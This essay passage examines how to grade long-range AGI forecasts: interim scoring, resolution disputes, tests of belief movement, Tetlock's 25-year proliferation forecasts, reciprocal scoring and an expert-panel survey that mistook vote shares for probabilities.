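The grader can also compute an interim CRPS by adding up the Brier penalties only for cut-off dates that have passed. After five years, Fay's interim score is 0.42 and Gus's is 0.03.

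Few old forecasts can be scored in either way. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) sought lessons from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found little of value. Many were too vague to judge, and forecasters had rarely said how confident they were. He adds that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if a government agency no longer reliably measures the predicted quantity.

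### When people disagree about whether it has happened

The calculation above assumes that everyone agrees AGI hasn't arrived. If a grader decides that an existing system counts, the forecasters who said 30% and 5% get penalties of 1.20 and 3.00 instead, and the ratio becomes 6 in favour of the first. The first forecaster's lead in that case is much larger than the second's lead if AGI hasn't arrived, so a 15% chance that a later ruling will count a system that exists today is enough to make their expected scores about equal.

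Naming a judge is one way to avoid the dispute. The 2022 persuasion tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he doesn't, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.09. If he does, it will favour the experts by a ratio of 9. The question tests forecasts of what Bostrom will say, which depends on his standards as well as on the technology.

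The Forecasting Research Institute uses a vote of its expert panel to decide whether AGI exists. In spring 2026 it asked the panelists for the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. The Institute describes AGI in two ways. In the main text, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In a footnote, it must outperform the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system could meet the first description years before the second, or meet the second while being too expensive for the first.

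The panel's headline date of 2050 is the median expert's answer assuming that a majority agrees at some point before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The experts' conditional forecast puts 25% of its probability before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall probabilities of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. Agreement therefore becomes as likely as not around 2057, although medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. If 2039 ends without a majority, the logarithmic penalty for the experts' forecast will be only about 0.22.

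### What revisions can reveal

A grader can also judge forecasters by how their probabilities change, without knowing the outcome. Forecasters who expect to assign a higher probability next year to AGI by 2035 should raise it now, because their reason for expecting the change is already evidence. An honest and well-informed forecaster's next probability should therefore equal the current one on average.

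Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$. For a change from $p$ to $p'$, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p')$$

Since $p'$ equals $p$ on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. A forecaster who keeps drifting back towards 50% will move more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

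One forecaster gave a 40% chance to an AI silver medal in 2024 and, if the silver came, a 20% chance to gold in 2025. If gold was impossible without the silver, its probability starts at 8%, and the initial uncertainty is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The probability of gold becomes 20% or 0% after the 2024 Olympiad, then 100% or 0% after the 2025 one. The expected movement is 0.0096 in the first step and 0.0640 in the second, for a total of 0.0736, which equals the initial uncertainty.

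But both medals were won. The forecast went from 8% to 20% to 100%, a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.65, nearly nine times the expected amount. Nothing was wrong with the forecaster's reasoning. Forecasts move this much when an unlikely event happens, so the test becomes informative only over many questions.

Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a single forecast record would have to move to be evidence against rational updating. If a rational forecast starts at 50% and eventually resolves, its expected movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, is 0.25. They prove that this total would exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and numerical work suggests that the true 5% threshold is near 1.31. A forecast that moved ten points up or down every month would add 0.01 a month and take almost eleven years to reach 1.31.

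Too little movement on a single question can't prove that a forecaster is updating badly. If AGI would arrive without warning, the probability of its arriving by 2035 should fall slightly each month until it arrives or the deadline passes, and the sum of the squared changes would be tiny.

For a large collection of forecasts, one suggested rule is to trust the usual statistical test only if total movement is at least 3. That takes at least 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%. Total movement was far higher in a set of forecasts that over 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting alone is unlikely to explain this, because people with a true belief of 50% would have had to report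 numbers spread over a range about 50 points wide.

Workers do much worse when they forecast their own earnings. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to these forecasts and found more than five times as much movement as the reduction in uncertainty allowed. The error may also depend on how strong the evidence is. According to Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters see many minor announcements and an occasional major advance such as Minerva or o3, so they could easily make both errors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

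### AGI dates that move

Metaculus's best-known AGI forecasts are median dates, which are harder to test for rationality than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person if the spread of the forecast is unknown. If the spread is known, the forecasts can be tested, because for a rational person the expected squared movement of the mean date equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance.

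Suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI moves three years earlier, a squared movement of 9. The revision is unremarkable if the distribution had a standard deviation of ten years, and therefore a variance of 100. But if the standard deviation was two years, the variance was 4, and this single revision is more than twice the squared movement expected over the forecast's whole life.

The median date in a forecast should usually move later as time passes without the event. In March 2023, the headline on Leong's post put Metaculus's AGI forecast ten years away, or around 2033. If the forecasters had given AGI a constant chance of arriving each year, the median would have stayed ten years away and moved to 2036 by 2026. If it had stayed at 2033, the forecast would have looked unchanged, even though the forecasters now expected faster AI progress.

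Forecast dates that keep moving earlier are therefore more suspicious than dates that keep moving later. The researchers' dates for HLMI moved earlier in each of the three new waves of the survey. But different people answered each time, and three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely.

Metaculus has the same problem of changing membership. Its combined forecast weights recent answers heavily, so the date can jump when a group of optimists joins, even if there is no news and nobody changes their mind. A handful of revisions since 2025 isn't enough to tell whether the crowd is biased, its membership has changed, or it responded sensibly to surprising news. A cleaner test would track the same people's probabilities for a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2030, across many AI questions.

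The expert panel has begun to collect similar data. Its members rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with their answers in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since all of them saw the same nine months of news, this is closer to one independent revision than to 264. If the average rises again in most of the coming survey rounds, the panelists will have been too slow to react.

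### Does short-run accuracy help to choose between long-run views?

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy so far was no guide to whose view of the distant future to adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their probabilities for various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

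The accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about the risks, so favouring the accurate ones would hardly change the overall estimate. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range, because nobody yet knows which long-run forecasts are right. Luck also makes real correlations look weaker. If luck accounted for 70% of the variance in measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.16. With 38 resolved questions, many of them unrelated to AI, luck probably accounted for a large share of it. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

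In the AI Digest survey too, respondents with longer timelines had only a small lead, which Epoch AI found was not statistically significant.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how closely benchmark scores track real progress towards AGI. On average, respondents with short timelines predicted higher scores, but someone with Erdil's view could make the same benchmark forecasts as Lifland and get the same grade.

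A short-run question helps to judge between long-run views only if people who hold those views answer it differently. If people who expect AGI by 2035 give some development a 60% chance and sceptics give it 50%, its arrival favours the first group's view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends looking for groups of early indicators that are each strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another. Weakly related indicators are hard to find in AI because milestones tend to arrive together.

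### Forecasts that took 25 years to grade

Direct evidence about long-range accuracy is rare because someone has to collect the probabilities and then wait for the outcomes. Tetlock did this as a side project of his study known for comparing experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

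Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them were classed as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The table gives the average Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues report. The skill scores, calculated from their figures, compare each group with a forecast that uses the overall share of changes as the probability of change for every question.

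| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | Experts' skill | Non-experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | **0.034** | 0.057 | **56%** | 25% |
| Borders | 0.097 | **0.092** | 24% | **28%** |

Both groups showed some skill in forecasting up to 25 years ahead, which is more than a thorough sceptic would expect. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but did not clearly improve those about borders, where the difference between the groups was small and could easily be luck.

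Scores on both subjects got worse the further ahead the forecasts looked, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear questions. Part of this happened because more of the events had occurred by the later dates. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved "yes" after 5 years, compared with five after 25 years. The best constant forecast, which gives every question the same probability, would therefore have scored 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25. The forecasters' scores rose by about half as much, so they didn't get worse relative to that baseline.

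The nuclear result depends on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every "yes", and Pakistan and North Korea count in both years' questions. The test of the experts' lead treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, which makes the lead look more certain than it is. The paper also notes that the form allowed only multiples of 10%, and that 65% of all answers were zero. Events that nearly happened would also have changed the result. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated that advantage.

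Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The researchers could list the plausible candidates in advance, and experts could score well by ranking Pakistan above Sweden, but there is no such list for AGI. The study is good evidence that people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but weak evidence that anyone can predict when a single technology will arrive.

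Large collections of ordinary forecasts don't establish how accurate long-range forecasts are. On PredictionBook, a website where anyone can post a question, forecasts made further ahead scored slightly better. On any one question, later forecasts are usually more accurate, so the pattern is probably due to people asking easier questions about the distant future. Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than assigning 50% to every question range from less than a day to about 18 years, depending on the website and the curve fitted to the data. Almost none of those forecasts were made more than ten years ahead.

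### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed in 2021, grades forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. The organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer, so they can grade a forecast about 2050 within days.

The hope is that the best way to predict another careful team's answer is to study the question carefully. Karger and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, in which nobody can score better by changing only their own answer. But if all the forecasters answered 50% without reading the question, they would also get perfect scores, and nobody could gain by switching to an honest answer. The organisers therefore have to prevent the teams from colluding and discourage lazy guessing.

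The main objection is that the method rewards consensus. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, but expects the other team's median to be 15%. If that expectation is right, the squared penalty is 0.0625 for reporting 40% and zero for reporting 15%. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to report 15%, and readers don't learn the reasons for 40%.

The method can't detect a mistake that both teams share. If Hypermind's forecasters had been split into two teams in 2021 and graded on each other's predictions for the MATH benchmark, both teams would probably have made the same forecast, which was far too low, and earned nearly perfect scores.

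Karger and colleagues partly accept this. They call such measures a "silver standard" and say trust in them should depend on whether they reduce noise and bias and predict real outcomes. They recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and report that the two kinds of score are highly correlated in the short run. That is encouraging, but short-run forecasters regularly find out when their whole group was wrong. AGI forecasters have had no such correction, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

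### When a vote share became a probability

It is easy to mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events, as happened with the expert panel's first survey in summer 2025. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match. The published report treated the average answers as probabilities and stated that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

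In November 2025 a critic pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists could both answer 23% while believing very different things:

| Belief | Expected vote for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| A 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| Certainty that 23% will choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate" | 23% | 0% |

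The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a panelist sees a 51% chance of a transformation so dramatic that everyone would vote "rapid", and expects no "rapid" votes otherwise. The panelist's best forecast of the "rapid" share is the average, 51%, under a squared penalty and the median, 100%, under absolute error. Unless panelists know how the organisers will score them, readers can't tell whether an answer is an average or a median.

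By early December, the Institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction changes how the forecast should be graded. If 40% of panelists choose "rapid" in 2030, 23% will have been an underestimate, whereas a 23% probability would have to be graded against a yes-or-no outcome.

Another complaint is that even the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress, and rewording the result doesn't settle it. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. The critic thought this was close to AGI, while one of the report's authors said some people thought the scenario had already been achieved. The author added that a panelist who expects even less progress can still choose "slow" as the best match. But a vote for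 "slow" in 2030 could then mean either that AI had done everything in the description or that it had barely improved.

The panel's newer AGI question avoids the original error because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree. The answers are still forecasts of what the panelists will say, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045.
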